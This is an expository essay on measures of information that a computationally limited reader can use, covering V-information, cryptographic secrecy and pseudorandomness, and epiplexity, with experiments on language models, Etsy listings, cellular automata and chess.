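The average score over all examples is the V-information. A single example can score below zero when the input leads the model away from the recorded answer. In a test set of sentences marked as grammatical or not, "Wash you!", marked ungrammatical, scored −4.6 bits. The model that saw the sentence gave the recorded answer about a twenty-fifth of the probability given by the model that didn't see it. "It is a golden hair", marked grammatical, scored −3.3 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences were mislabelled. The score also depends on the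 collection an example comes from, so they would expect "That was great!" to score differently among restaurant reviews than among film reviews.

Hewitt and colleagues extend V-information to readers who already know something. If K is the background knowledge,

I_V(X→Y|K) = H_V(Y|K) − H_V(Y|X,K).

This conditional V-information corrects a fault in the classical version, which assigned no value to a cipher key. Suppose the enemy draws a new key for each order, and let V contain the rules that can decipher with a known key but can't search for an unknown one. The intercept gives 0 bits about the harbour without the key and 3 bits with it. In the exclusive-or example, a reader who already knows B gets 1 bit from A if it can use the product AB, and 0 bits if it can't.

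Conditioning can change the conclusion of an experiment. ELMo, an older language model, has an input layer followed by two more layers. The first of these two gave a reader 0.20 bits more about a word's part of speech than the input layer did, and the second gave 0.16 bits more, which suggested that ELMo loses grammatical information between them. Hewitt and colleagues then let the reader use the input layer together with each later layer. The gains over the input layer alone were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the input layer already supplied.

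Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. For a small language model, the tweets contained 0.65 bits of information about the label, and a list of offensive words accounted for 0.56 of those bits. Given those words, the rest of the tweet added only between 0.01 and 0.1 bits, so a model can do well on this test by looking for offensive words.

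### Shop listings that tell models more and people no more

Frey and Ethayarajh applied the measure to more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, decide whether to select or pass over each product. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller open model, to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text, separately for listings from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The sample had equal numbers of both decisions, so a listing could contain at most 1 bit of usable information about the decision on average.

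The older listings contained 0.645 bits and the newer ones 0.143 bits more, which is 40% of the possible increase. When human volunteers judged how well someone with the listing could predict their own choices, the newer listings scored 0.015 bits lower, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.044 to 0.014. So the newer listings were more informative for the models, but the study did not detect a gain for people.

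Frey and Ethayarajh tested other explanations for the increase. When GPT-5-mini rewrote old listings without changing the facts, usable information rose by only 0.018 bits, so polished machine prose can't account for most of the observed increase. Descriptions of medicines, which follow fixed templates, showed no increase. Adjusting for price, reviews and similar factors reduced the increase to 0.117 bits. But the data are observational and can't show that sellers were writing for AI systems. More usable information also doesn't mean that the model picks more products, since a listing can make a rejection easier to predict.

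### The family is a stand-in for the reader

V-information depends on the family of predictors V, which the theory doesn't specify. The pair (A, B) contains 0 bits about Y for one family and 1 bit for another, and both answers are correct. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about the reader, chosen on grounds outside the theory, and decline to name a correct one. The choice can reverse a finding. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that two representations can appear different when compared using a rigid family and identical when compared using a more expressive one. Xu and colleagues found that data scrubbed of a sensitive attribute for one family of attackers can still reveal it to another.

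V-information can overstate what a reader can use, even when the family V is well chosen. Suppose the enemy uses the same key for the whole war, and let V be all programs that run in under an hour. For every possible key, including the right one, V contains a quick program with that key built in. The definition uses the best rule in V, so by this measure the intercepts contain 3 bits about each harbour, even though the analysts can't tell which program to run. V-information doesn't count the work of finding the rule, much as Shannon's entropy doesn't count the work of compiling the table.

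Pimentel and Cotterell make a related criticism, that V-information ignores how much data the reader has had to learn from. In their alternative, Bayesian mutual information, a reader starts with prior beliefs, updates them on a given number of examples, and then makes predictions that are scored under the true probabilities. As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches V-information. With few examples it can be negative. Suppose a worthless rumour names one of the eight harbours at random, and the analysts, who trust it slightly, give that harbour a probability of 2/9 and the others 1/9 each. Their average loss rises from 3 bits to 3.045, while the rumour's V-information is zero because the best rule ignores it. In experiments with very little training data, Pimentel and Cotterell found that a reader given the rich representations of large language models predicted worse than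 one that learned only how common each answer was.

Sometimes the reader can't be measured directly. Frey and Ethayarajh wanted to know what ChatGPT could get from a listing, but they couldn't train ChatGPT on blanks and on listings, as the method requires. Instead, they had GPT-5-mini make the decisions and trained Llama to predict them. When they repeated the analysis with other models, prompts and answer words, the increase was always positive but varied in size, with most estimates between 0.09 and 0.17 bits.

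## How much can data contain that no feasible reader can extract?

RoBERTa's layers changed the amount of usable information by fractions of a bit. Cryptographers deliberately create much larger differences in usable information. They want anyone with the key to recover the whole message from a ciphertext and anyone without it to learn nothing about the message, and they can achieve this in two very different ways.

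### Ciphertext that tells nobody anything

Shannon defined perfect secrecy in 1949. A cipher has it if seeing the ciphertext c never changes the probability of any message m:

p(m|c) = p(m).

The ciphertext and the message then have zero mutual information, as in the one-bit exclusive-or example.

With most ciphers, the ciphertext contains some information about the message. Smart's *Cryptography* gives a toy cipher with four possible messages and three keys. One of its ciphertexts rules out two of the messages and raises the probability of a third from 30% to 86%. On average, a ciphertext removes 0.87 of the reader's 1.95 bits of uncertainty about the message.

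The toy cipher has too few keys for perfect secrecy, which requires that every message remain possible whatever the ciphertext. Each message therefore needs a key that turns the ciphertext into it. One key turns a ciphertext into only one message, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. The enemy could hide a choice among eight harbours with a key of three binary digits. To protect every possible message of 1,000 binary digits, the key needs at least 1,000 digits.

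The one-time pad, which Gilbert Vernam patented in 1917, uses a random key exactly as long as the message. The sender combines each binary digit of the message with one digit of the key by exclusive-or. For letters, the sender numbers the alphabet from 0 to 25 and adds each key letter to a message letter, going back to 0 after 25. In Smart's example, the key FUIAT turns HELLO into MYTLH. But the key ZKCSA would produce the same ciphertext from NORTH, as would UKZSA from SOUTH. All keys are equally likely, so an unlimited reader who tries all 12 million of them gets every possible five-letter string and learns only the message's length.

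Bloemer (2006) notes that perfect secrecy holds against an adversary who has unlimited computing power but is not omniscient. The adversary can read the message only with the key, however fast their computer is.

### How much ciphertext gives a short key away

Delivering a key as long as the message is inconvenient, so most ciphers use a short key for long messages. Shannon calculated how much ciphertext a reader with unlimited computing power needs to find such a key, and called this length the unicity distance.

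If letters were random, each would have log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits of entropy. Meaningful English has only about 1.5 bits per letter, because spelling, grammar and sense make most strings of letters impossible. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English. Only a fraction of about 2^(−3.2n) of all n-letter strings make sense.

If the key has 128 bits and decrypting an n-letter message with a wrong key gives random letters, about 2^(128 − 3.2n) wrong keys will produce sensible English by chance.

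| Letters of ciphertext | Wrong keys that give sensible English |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 30 | 2³², or about 4 billion |
| 40 | about 1 |
| 50 | 2⁻³², or about 1 chance in 4 billion |

The unicity distance is 128/3.2 = 40 letters. A longer ciphertext almost certainly has only one sensible decryption. Compressing messages before encrypting them increases the distance by removing some of the redundancy.

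The same arithmetic shows why a one-time pad is secure for only one message. The pad adds 4.7 bits of key per letter, which is more than the 3.2 bits of redundancy, so even an unlimited reader can never determine the message. If the sender uses the pad for two messages, their combined redundancy of 6.4 bits per position exceeds the 4.7 bits of key, and an unlimited reader can recover both if they are long enough. An ordinary reader may be able to as well, because subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the messages. The reader can then guess a word in one message and check whether the matching letters in the other make sense.

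If a message is encrypted with a 128-bit key, 40 letters of ciphertext are enough to determine it. But a machine testing 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about 10¹³ years to try every key.

### Easy to compute, hard to undo

Modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to invert. A function f is easy to compute if it can be computed in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length n. Under the standard definition, given in Vadhan's *Computational Entropy* (2019), f is infeasible to invert if every efficient algorithm, given only f(x) for a random input x, has a negligible probability of finding an input that produces f(x). A negligible probability shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

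The algorithm succeeds if it finds any input with the right output, even if that input isn't the original x. Otherwise a function that turned every input into 0 would count as one-way, since nobody could tell which x we had picked. We pick x at random because a cipher that is hard to break for only a few keys protects hardly anyone.

Multiplying two large random primes seems to be one-way, because nobody has published an efficient method for ordinary computers to recover the primes from their product. *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) lists other candidates from number theory, coding theory and the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. But nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then none exist,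 because anyone can quickly check a proposed input by computing the function on it. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has shown that this would guarantee a one-way function.

A one-way function is not enough to hide the harbour. Xu and colleagues use the example of RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. The public key and the ciphertext together determine the message, so the analysts lack only a feasible way to compute it. In its simplest form, RSA always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. If the enemy sends only the name of a harbour, the analysts can learn all 3 bits without inverting the function, by encrypting all eight names with the public key and seeing which result matches.

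Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, set a stricter requirement, that an adversary who knows the encryption method and sees the ciphertext should gain no information about the message. Their later paper, *Probabilistic Encryption*, makes this precise by requiring that anything a reader can efficiently compute about the message from the ciphertext could also be efficiently computed without it. Cryptographers call this semantic security. It adapts perfect secrecy, which assumes readers with unlimited computation, to readers who can only compute efficiently.

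Goldwasser and Micali achieve it by adding coin tosses, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. The sender encrypts one binary digit at a time, using a public number N that is the product of two secret primes. If N = 21, for example, the sender picks at random from 1, 4 and 16 to send a 0, and from 5, 17 and 20 to send a 1. The first three numbers are remainders of squares after division by 21 (10² = 100 leaves 16, for instance), and the other three are not. The recipient knows that 21 = 3 × 7 and can divide the number received by 3, which leaves a remainder of 1 if the digit was 0 and 2 if it was 1. When N has hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two kinds of number apart without the secret primes. If no efficient way exists, the scheme is semantically secure for every set of messages, whatever their probabilities.

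### A 256-bit seed that looks like a million random bits

To say that data "look random" to efficient readers, we need a definition of looking alike. Let T be a test that takes a string and answers 1 or 0. Two sources of strings, X and Y, are computationally indistinguishable if

|Pr[T(X) = 1] − Pr[T(Y) = 1]|

is negligible for every efficient test T. Vadhan credits this idea to Goldwasser and Micali as well.

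A pseudorandom generator is an efficient, deterministic function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from a random one.

The output has to pass every efficient test, including tests that nobody has thought of yet. Håstad and colleagues contrast this with older generators, which only had to pass a list of standard statistical tests. The popular linear congruential generator passes many of these tests but fails the stricter requirement. For example, one such generator starts with 5, and at each step multiplies by 7, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 101. This gives 5, 38, 67, 68, 75, 23. A reader who doesn't know the constants can take the differences between neighbours: 33, 29, 1, 7, −52. For any three consecutive differences, the product of the outer two minus the square of the middle one is a multiple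 of the unknown divisor. The results here are −808, 202 and −101, and the largest number that divides all three is 101. The reader can then easily work out the multiplier and the added constant, and predict the next number, 63.

Modern generators are harder to predict. According to Finzi and colleagues, the machine-learning library JAX produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a cipher whose key is the seed.

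Suppose a generator of this type stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits. Applying a function can't increase entropy, so the output has at most 256 bits of entropy. A reader with unlimited computing power could list all 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs and then predict the string one bit at a time. After somewhat more than 256 bits, only one seed would still fit, and the reader would know the remaining bits. The total loss in the prediction game would be about 256 bits.

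An efficient reader never gets to that point. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that passing every efficient test is equivalent to another property: no efficient reader who has seen the string so far can guess the next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin. So the efficient reader loses about 1 bit on every bit of output, or about a million in total. Finzi and colleagues prove a version of this for time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to a reader with a fixed computing budget. For n bits of output and readers limited to polynomial time, it is more than

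n − 2 − nε,

where ε is the largest advantage that an efficient test can have. If ε is one in a billion, a million bits of output have at least 999,997 bits of time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues also prove that these readers find almost no structure to learn in the output.

Håstad and colleagues call the larger figure computational entropy. A source has at least h bits of it if it is computationally indistinguishable from a source with h bits of Shannon entropy. Vadhan traces the general idea to Yao, who defined a different version in 1982 to study how far efficient programs can compress data.

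We can see where the extra entropy comes from in a simple case. Let f be a one-way function that gives a different n-bit output for every n-bit input. We pick a random input x and a random set of positions r, and let b be 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in those positions and 0 otherwise. We then publish f(x), r and b. Together, f(x) and r are 2n random bits, and they determine x and therefore b, so the published string has 2n + 1 bits but only 2n bits of entropy. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that no efficient reader who sees f(x) and r can guess b noticeably better than chance. To such readers, the string looks as if it had 2n + 1 bits of entropy. If we keep b and repeat the procedure with f(x) in place of x, we get a second bit like it, and a million rounds give a million bits.

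This works less neatly if many inputs share the same output, because f(x) is then no longer uniformly random. Håstad and colleagues handle the general case by running many independent copies of f and concentrating the entropy with hash functions, which scramble strings into shorter ones. They conclude that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. It is easier to prove that generators imply one-way functions, because a generator is already a one-way function. Anyone who could efficiently recover seeds from outputs could recognise the generator's strings, because hardly any random string of a million bits has a 256-bit seed.

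These definitions also avoid V-information's problem with a key that never changes. In cryptography, we fix the reader's program before drawing the key or seed, so the program could have the right one built in only by luck.

### The theorem doesn't cover a seed of 256 bits

Håstad and colleagues state their results asymptotically, so the results describe what happens as n grows without limit, not how hard a generator is to break at any particular length. An attack that takes 2^(n/100) steps is exponential, so it counts as infeasible, but for n = 256 it takes about six steps. An attack that takes n²⁰ steps is polynomial and counts as efficient, yet for n = 256 it takes 2¹⁶⁰ steps.

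The construction also requires a very long seed. Holenstein notes in *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions* that it needs on the order of n⁸ random bits to make a generator from a one-way function with n-bit inputs. Ignoring constant factors, a function with 256-bit inputs would require a seed of 2⁶⁴ bits, or about two million terabytes. A 256-bit seed would be enough only for a function with 2-bit inputs, which anyone can invert by trying all four inputs. Holenstein reduces the requirement to roughly n⁴ for functions that satisfy a stronger security condition, but 256-bit inputs would still require gigabytes of seed. Vadhan describes later constructions that are much simpler and more efficient than the original.

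So our confidence in a real generator with a 256-bit seed comes from failed attempts to break such generators, not from this theorem. Many capable people have tried, and they have published nothing much better than trying every seed.

### Protection by missing facts and by missing computing power

Suppose the analysts intercept a long order that names the harbour, and that the enemy uses a new key for every message. The number of bits they can learn about the harbour depends on how the enemy encrypted the order:

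| What the analysts have | Unlimited reader without the key | Efficient reader without the key | Reader with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time-pad ciphertext | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ciphertext from a good cipher with a short key | 3 | about 0, if the cipher is as hard to break as we think | 3 |
| The order in plain text | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With a one-time pad, the analysts are missing a fact they can't work out from the ciphertext. If the enemy picked the pad at random, used it once and kept it secret, no future computer or mathematical discovery will change the zeros in the first row. Only finding the key, or learning about the harbour in some other way, will help.

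The 0 in the second row depends on an unproven assumption. Smart calls a cipher computationally secure if the best possible attack needs an infeasible number of operations, but he points out that nobody can prove this of a real cipher, because there may always be a better attack than the best one known. Some systems are called "provably secure", but the proof only shows that breaking them would be as hard as solving another problem, such as factoring a large number. Smart advises readers to expect any computationally secure system to be broken at some point, by faster computers or a better algorithm. An enemy can also store ciphertext until one of these advances, or a quantum computer, makes it possible to decrypt.

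The threshold for "infeasible" also rises as computers get faster. Smart's textbook sets it at 2⁸⁰ operations. The fastest supercomputers now perform more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, and at that rate 2⁸⁰ operations take two weeks. The book also lists DES, an older American encryption standard, as computationally secure. DES keys have only 56 bits, so finding one takes at most 2⁵⁶ attempts, far below the book's threshold.

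### Data that nobody designed to be hard to read

Cryptography shows that the gap between what data contain and what a feasible reader can extract could be almost total, but not how large the gap is for a chemistry paper or a set of medical records. Cryptographers choose their functions carefully and their keys at random, so that nearly every ciphertext is hard to read. Nobody designed scientific text or medical records that way, so the theorems about ciphers don't limit what a more capable reader might infer from such data, even if one-way functions exist.

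No theorem guarantees that a more capable reader will infer more. Suppose doctors can't tell from a set of records which patients will develop a certain disease. The records may contain a pattern nobody has found, in which case better methods will help. Or the disease may depend on an unmeasured factor that nothing in the records reflects. In that case the records are like one-time-pad ciphertext, and only new data will help.

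If pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient test can always distinguish data that contain hidden information from data that contain none. Suppose we encrypt one copy of a long message with a truly random pad and another with a generator's output. The first ciphertext contains nothing about the message, while an unlimited reader could recover the whole message from the second. An efficient test that could tell these ciphertexts apart could also tell the generator's output from true randomness, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out. So if every available method finds nothing in some data, that alone doesn't prove there is nothing to find.

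Ordinary data are usually somewhere in between. A semantically secure cipher hides every property of the message at once, but even a hurried reader learns something from a medical record, and a specialist learns more. For weak readers, we can sometimes prove a gap without assuming anything about one-way functions. We needed only a little algebra to show that the logistic reader in the exclusive-or example got none of the 1 bit available.

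Milder gaps also exist between readers who can all do a reasonable amount of computation. Finzi and colleagues mention cryptographic schemes that rely on the difference between linear and quadratic time. In a scheme Ralph Merkle published in 1978, one person sends another a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and contains a serial number and a key. The recipient solves one puzzle at random and announces its serial number, and both people then use its key. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle has that serial number, so they have to solve about half a million on average. At a million steps per second, the recipient needs one second and the eavesdropper needs almost six days. With a computer 500,000 times as fast, the eavesdropper would also need only one second. If ordinary data contain gaps of this size, a realistic increase in computing power could close them.

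Other schemes rely on circuit depth, the number of steps a computation must do one after another. Depth may matter for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each word, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence. It can do more if it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, a technique called chain of thought. A text might therefore contain information that a model can use when it reasons in writing but not when it has to answer immediately. Finzi and colleagues think gaps like these are probably relevant to machine learning, though their theorems cover only the boundary between polynomial time and everything slower.

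## How much learnable structure does a limited reader find in data?

V-information measures how much a reader can learn from data about a chosen question Y. But people who collect text to train a language model don't know which questions others will later ask it. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that needs no question, called epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"). It is the amount of structure, in bits, that a reader with a fixed amount of computation learns from data. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which we discussed with pseudorandom generators.

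### Describing data in two parts

Epiplexity builds on the principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen developed for choosing between models. To describe a file, we write down a model as a program and then encode the file using the model's probabilities. The encoded file takes as many bits as the model's total log-loss on the file. The best model is the one that gives the smallest combined length for the program and the encoded file.

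For example, suppose a file contains a million binary digits, 90% of them ones, in no particular order. With made-up but plausible program lengths, three possible models compare as follows:

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the file, given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Every digit has a 90% chance of being 1 | 120 | 469,000 | 469,120 |
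| The file is exactly this one (followed by a copy) | 1,000,100 | 0 | 1,000,100 |

The second model wins, and it divides the file into 120 bits of structure and 469,000 bits of noise.

If programs can run for any length of time, this method finds little structure even where we would expect a lot. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (dated 2025), a blog post about the theory, gives the example of all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A short program can generate them by listing every string and keeping those that pass the check. So an unlimited reader finds almost no structure in mathematics, for much the same reason that Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure found no information in deduction. A reader with limited time would do better with a longer program that stores the most reusable pieces of mathematics.

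### Adding a time limit

Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that finish within T steps. Each program must be able to do two things in that time: calculate the probability of any given data, and generate random samples with those probabilities. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + average of log₂ (1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits and X is usually a whole dataset. Then

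S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = average of log₂ (1/P*(X)).

S_T is the epiplexity and H_T is the time-bounded entropy. Both are small for a file that just repeats 01. For a million fair coin tosses, H_T is about a million bits and S_T is only the length of a program that assigns heads and tails equal probability on each toss.

The output of a pseudorandom generator has almost the same figures as the coin tosses. As we saw, n bits of it have a time-bounded entropy of more than n − 2 − nε for readers limited to polynomial time. The fifty-fifty program describes any n bits in n + c bits, where c is its own length, so the smallest total is at most n + c. H_T makes up nearly all of this total, so S_T is at most nε plus a constant.

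The definition also partly solves V-information's problem with a cipher key that never changes, since building a 128-bit key into a program adds about 128 bits to its length. But the definition doesn't count the work of finding the key, because T limits only how long the finished program runs. Finzi and colleagues' methods for estimating epiplexity do include training in the running time, but their definition doesn't, even though they describe the time limit as covering both training and prediction.

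### Two ways to estimate it

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. They measure how much a network has learned by how many bits it takes to reproduce its training. Counting the bits in its weights would greatly overestimate what it has learned, since a network with a billion weights learns very little from a few examples.

One method, based on prequential coding, needs only the loss curve. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token (a character, word fragment or pixel) using the network's probabilities, and both then train their networks on it. They repeat this for each token, so their networks stay identical. The total message length is the area under the loss curve, and it pays for both the data and the trained network. To isolate the network's share, we subtract what the same data would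 cost under the final network:

S ≈ sum over training tokens of (loss when first seen − loss under the final network).

The amount of learnable structure a reader finds is the area between its loss curve and the curve's final level. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays there. The area is a triangle of 1 million bits. Training on another nine million tokens would add nothing to it, although those tokens would take 27 million bits to encode. The area is small both for pure noise, where the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, where it falls at once.

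The subtraction is a heuristic. Both message lengths can be longer than necessary, so their difference can be too high or too low. A program of the resulting length also might not be able to rebuild the network within the time limit.

The other method, requential coding, is rigorous in the sense that it gives an actual code for the network, with a known decoding time. It uses two networks. A teacher trains on the real data, and a student trains on samples with the teacher's probabilities. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate samples from a shared random seed, and the sender transmits only the number of the one to train on. The receiver, who has the same student and the same seed, can regenerate that sample without ever seeing the teacher. The sender picks the number by a rule that makes the accepted sample follow the teacher's probabilities. The cost of a step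 is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from student to teacher, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's samples with the student's probabilities. So

S ≈ sum over steps of KL(teacher ‖ student).

If the student already agrees with the teacher, the divergence is zero and the message takes only a few bits, however random the sample is. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Requential Coding* that the expected message length for each step is at most KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits, where KL is this divergence. With large batches of training data, the last two terms hardly matter. Sending a network this way could take prohibitively long, but we can find the length of the code just by running the training and adding up the divergences.

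Even this code describes one particular program, while epiplexity is the length of the best one. The combined length of the code's two parts is an upper limit on S_T + H_T, but it doesn't limit S_T alone, because the best program could be shorter, or longer and better at predicting.

Finzi and colleagues found that the loss-curve estimate is typically several times as large as the requential one, though the two mostly rank datasets similarly. They recommend the loss curve for rough comparisons because requential coding is usually 2 to 10 times slower. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that training a network directly on epiplexity would require a signal for each batch that takes little compute, which neither method provides.

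### Three short rules

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible combinations of these three states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from its starting state.

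| Rule | Next state of each cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's state | low | low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | high | low |
| 54 | Its own state, reversed if either neighbour is 1 | medium | high |

Under all three rules, the starting row determines the final row, so Shannon's conditional entropy is zero. But the rules differed greatly in how easily the transformers learned them. Under rule 15, the 48 reversals cancel out and the pattern moves 48 cells to the right, which the networks learned quickly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly as they trained with more computing power, so they were still learning structure.

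The three generating programs are about equally long and run for the same number of steps. So we can't tell from a program's length or number of steps how much a limited reader can learn from its output.

### Learning more than the author needed to know

A reader may also need a more complicated program than the one that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues cite an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a murder mystery that names the murderer near the end. To predict the name, a reader has to work it out from the clues, but the author may have chosen the murderer first and added the clues afterwards.

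In one experiment, a transformer was trained to predict the result of applying rule 30 for four steps to a row of 32 random cells, with the first h cells of the starting row hidden. The value of h ranged from 0 to 5. There are 2ʰ equally likely ways to fill in the hidden cells, and the loss fell to h bits per example, as expected. However, the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. This would make sense if the network tried all 2ʰ possibilities and eliminated those that didn't match the part of the result already revealed. The program that generated the examples does no such search and only applies the rule and deletes some cells. The measured epiplexity increased with h.

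A second experiment used a problem whose solution takes less computation. A random process produced sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, where the odds for each symbol depended on the one before. The network received the table of odds with anywhere from none to all of its eight parts missing. When nothing was missing, it only had to look up the odds, and when everything was missing, it had to estimate them all from the sequence so far. When only some parts were missing, it needed both skills, and the epiplexity was higher than at either extreme. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how far epiplexity can exceed the length of the generating program, but they haven't proved it.

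Even the order of the data can matter. Finzi and colleagues wrote out chess games from the website Lichess in two ways, with the moves either before or after the final position. An unlimited reader would find the same total information in both. A limited reader can easily get the position by playing out the moves, but would find it hard to infer the moves from the position. When transformers were trained with enough computing power, the position-first data had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. With little computing power the difference vanished, probably because the networks learned only surface patterns that both versions share.

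Finzi and colleagues then took a network trained on each version and trained it further on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The network trained on the version with positions first was significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Both networks did equally well at finding the best move in difficult chess puzzles.

### Text and images

Finzi and colleagues used requential coding to estimate the epiplexity of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with networks of up to 160 million parameters and a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The images contained the most information in total but the least structure. More than 99% of their information was random, mostly the exact brightness of individual pixels. Text had the most structure, but this was still only a tiny fraction of its information. Qiu and colleagues also found far more structure in text than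 in images.

Larger datasets are too expensive to test directly, so Finzi and colleagues combine the loss-curve estimate with published scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. For a dataset of D tokens, the epiplexity approaches

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1 − β)

as computing power grows, where D₀ and β describe how quickly the loss falls with more data. With their constants for language, β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion, a trillion tokens contain about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits of structure. That is 11 gigabytes, or about 3% of the total information. The same calculation for a trillion pixels from images of 32 by 32 gives 0.6 gigabytes, or about 0.15%.

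These figures also depend on how we present the data. Finzi and colleagues estimate considerably more structure in images when another network first converts them into codes for larger patches. This conversion may let the reader concentrate on what the picture shows rather than individual pixels.

### More computing power usually reveals more structure

A larger budget cannot increase the total S_T + H_T, because every program that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one. But the definition doesn't determine how the total divides between structure and randomness.

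For neural networks trained on natural data, learnable structure (S_T) usually rises and randomness (H_T) falls as computing power (T) increases. Finzi and colleagues derive this from two common observations, that larger networks learn more from each example and that returns diminish when only the network or only the dataset grows. With typical constants for language and modest computing power, S_T grows in proportion to T^0.19, while the part of H_T that better training could remove shrinks in proportion to T^−0.07. Ten times the computing power would reveal about 55% more structure and remove about 15% of the avoidable randomness. S_T eventually levels off at a limit set by the size of the dataset.

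Finzi and colleagues also found a counterexample, using rule 54 again but with 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Others first wrote out intermediate rows, one every four steps, and used them to predict the next. With small budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget increased. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity fell abruptly.

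The larger budget probably made it possible to use a much shorter program. Rule 54 fits in one line, but applying it step by step takes time, so a reader with too little time needs shortcuts. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network can learn to recognise them, predict where they will go and remember what happens when they meet. These shortcuts save time but make the program longer. Similarly, memorising the multiplication table lets someone answer faster than repeated addition does, but gives them more to remember.

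Epiplexity dropped for the more powerful reader because it could replace a collection of shortcuts with the rule behind them, and so needed fewer bits to describe the same data. The drop doesn't mean that this reader understood less. Writing out intermediate rows didn't help when they were eight or more steps apart, probably because each prediction was still hard and the extra rows meant more predictions to make.

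Background knowledge can have the same effect as computing power. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the theory to markets, considers a program that simulates financial crises. A risk model that has to discover the patterns itself can learn a lot from the simulated prices, but their epiplexity can collapse if the model also receives the simulator's source code.

Chess is a more familiar example. The rules take up a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but this would take an astronomical amount of time. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, instead uses a neural network with tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues suggest that natural data may be similar, because a simulation of basic physics might be a very short description of the world. No physically possible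 reader could run that simulation, so in practice they expect more computing power to keep revealing more structure in natural data.

### How reliable are the figures?

The theory guarantees far less structure than researchers have measured in experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, some data have epiplexity for polynomial-time readers that grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the number of bits. For a trillion bits, log₂ n is about 40. The proof uses data that depend on a secret key and shows that there are too few short programs to predict the data well for every key. Some key must therefore require a longer program, but the proof doesn't identify which one.

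Nobody has proved that a trillion tokens of text contain gigabytes of structure. A much shorter program might predict the text equally well in the same time, and training a neural network might never find it. The problem is worse for sophistication, an older measure that separates structure from noise without a time limit. A theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that nobody can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant, which is often no more than a few thousand bits.

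The estimates also depend on the type of network, the training method and the settings the researchers tried. Finzi and colleagues used transformers throughout and could test only a limited number of sizes. They think better choices would change the figures slightly and would rarely reverse a large difference between datasets. That is plausible for text and images, but the results can depend heavily on which programs the researchers include. In the rule 54 experiment, they would have missed the drop if they had tested only direct predictions.

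### Does more structure make data more useful?

Epiplexity counts relevant and irrelevant structure alike. If the analysts intercepted years of enemy weather reports, they might learn millions of bits about the local climate without learning anything about which harbour the enemy will attack. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task, as their chess puzzles showed. But they expect a network with more structure to reuse will generally do better on tasks it wasn't trained for.

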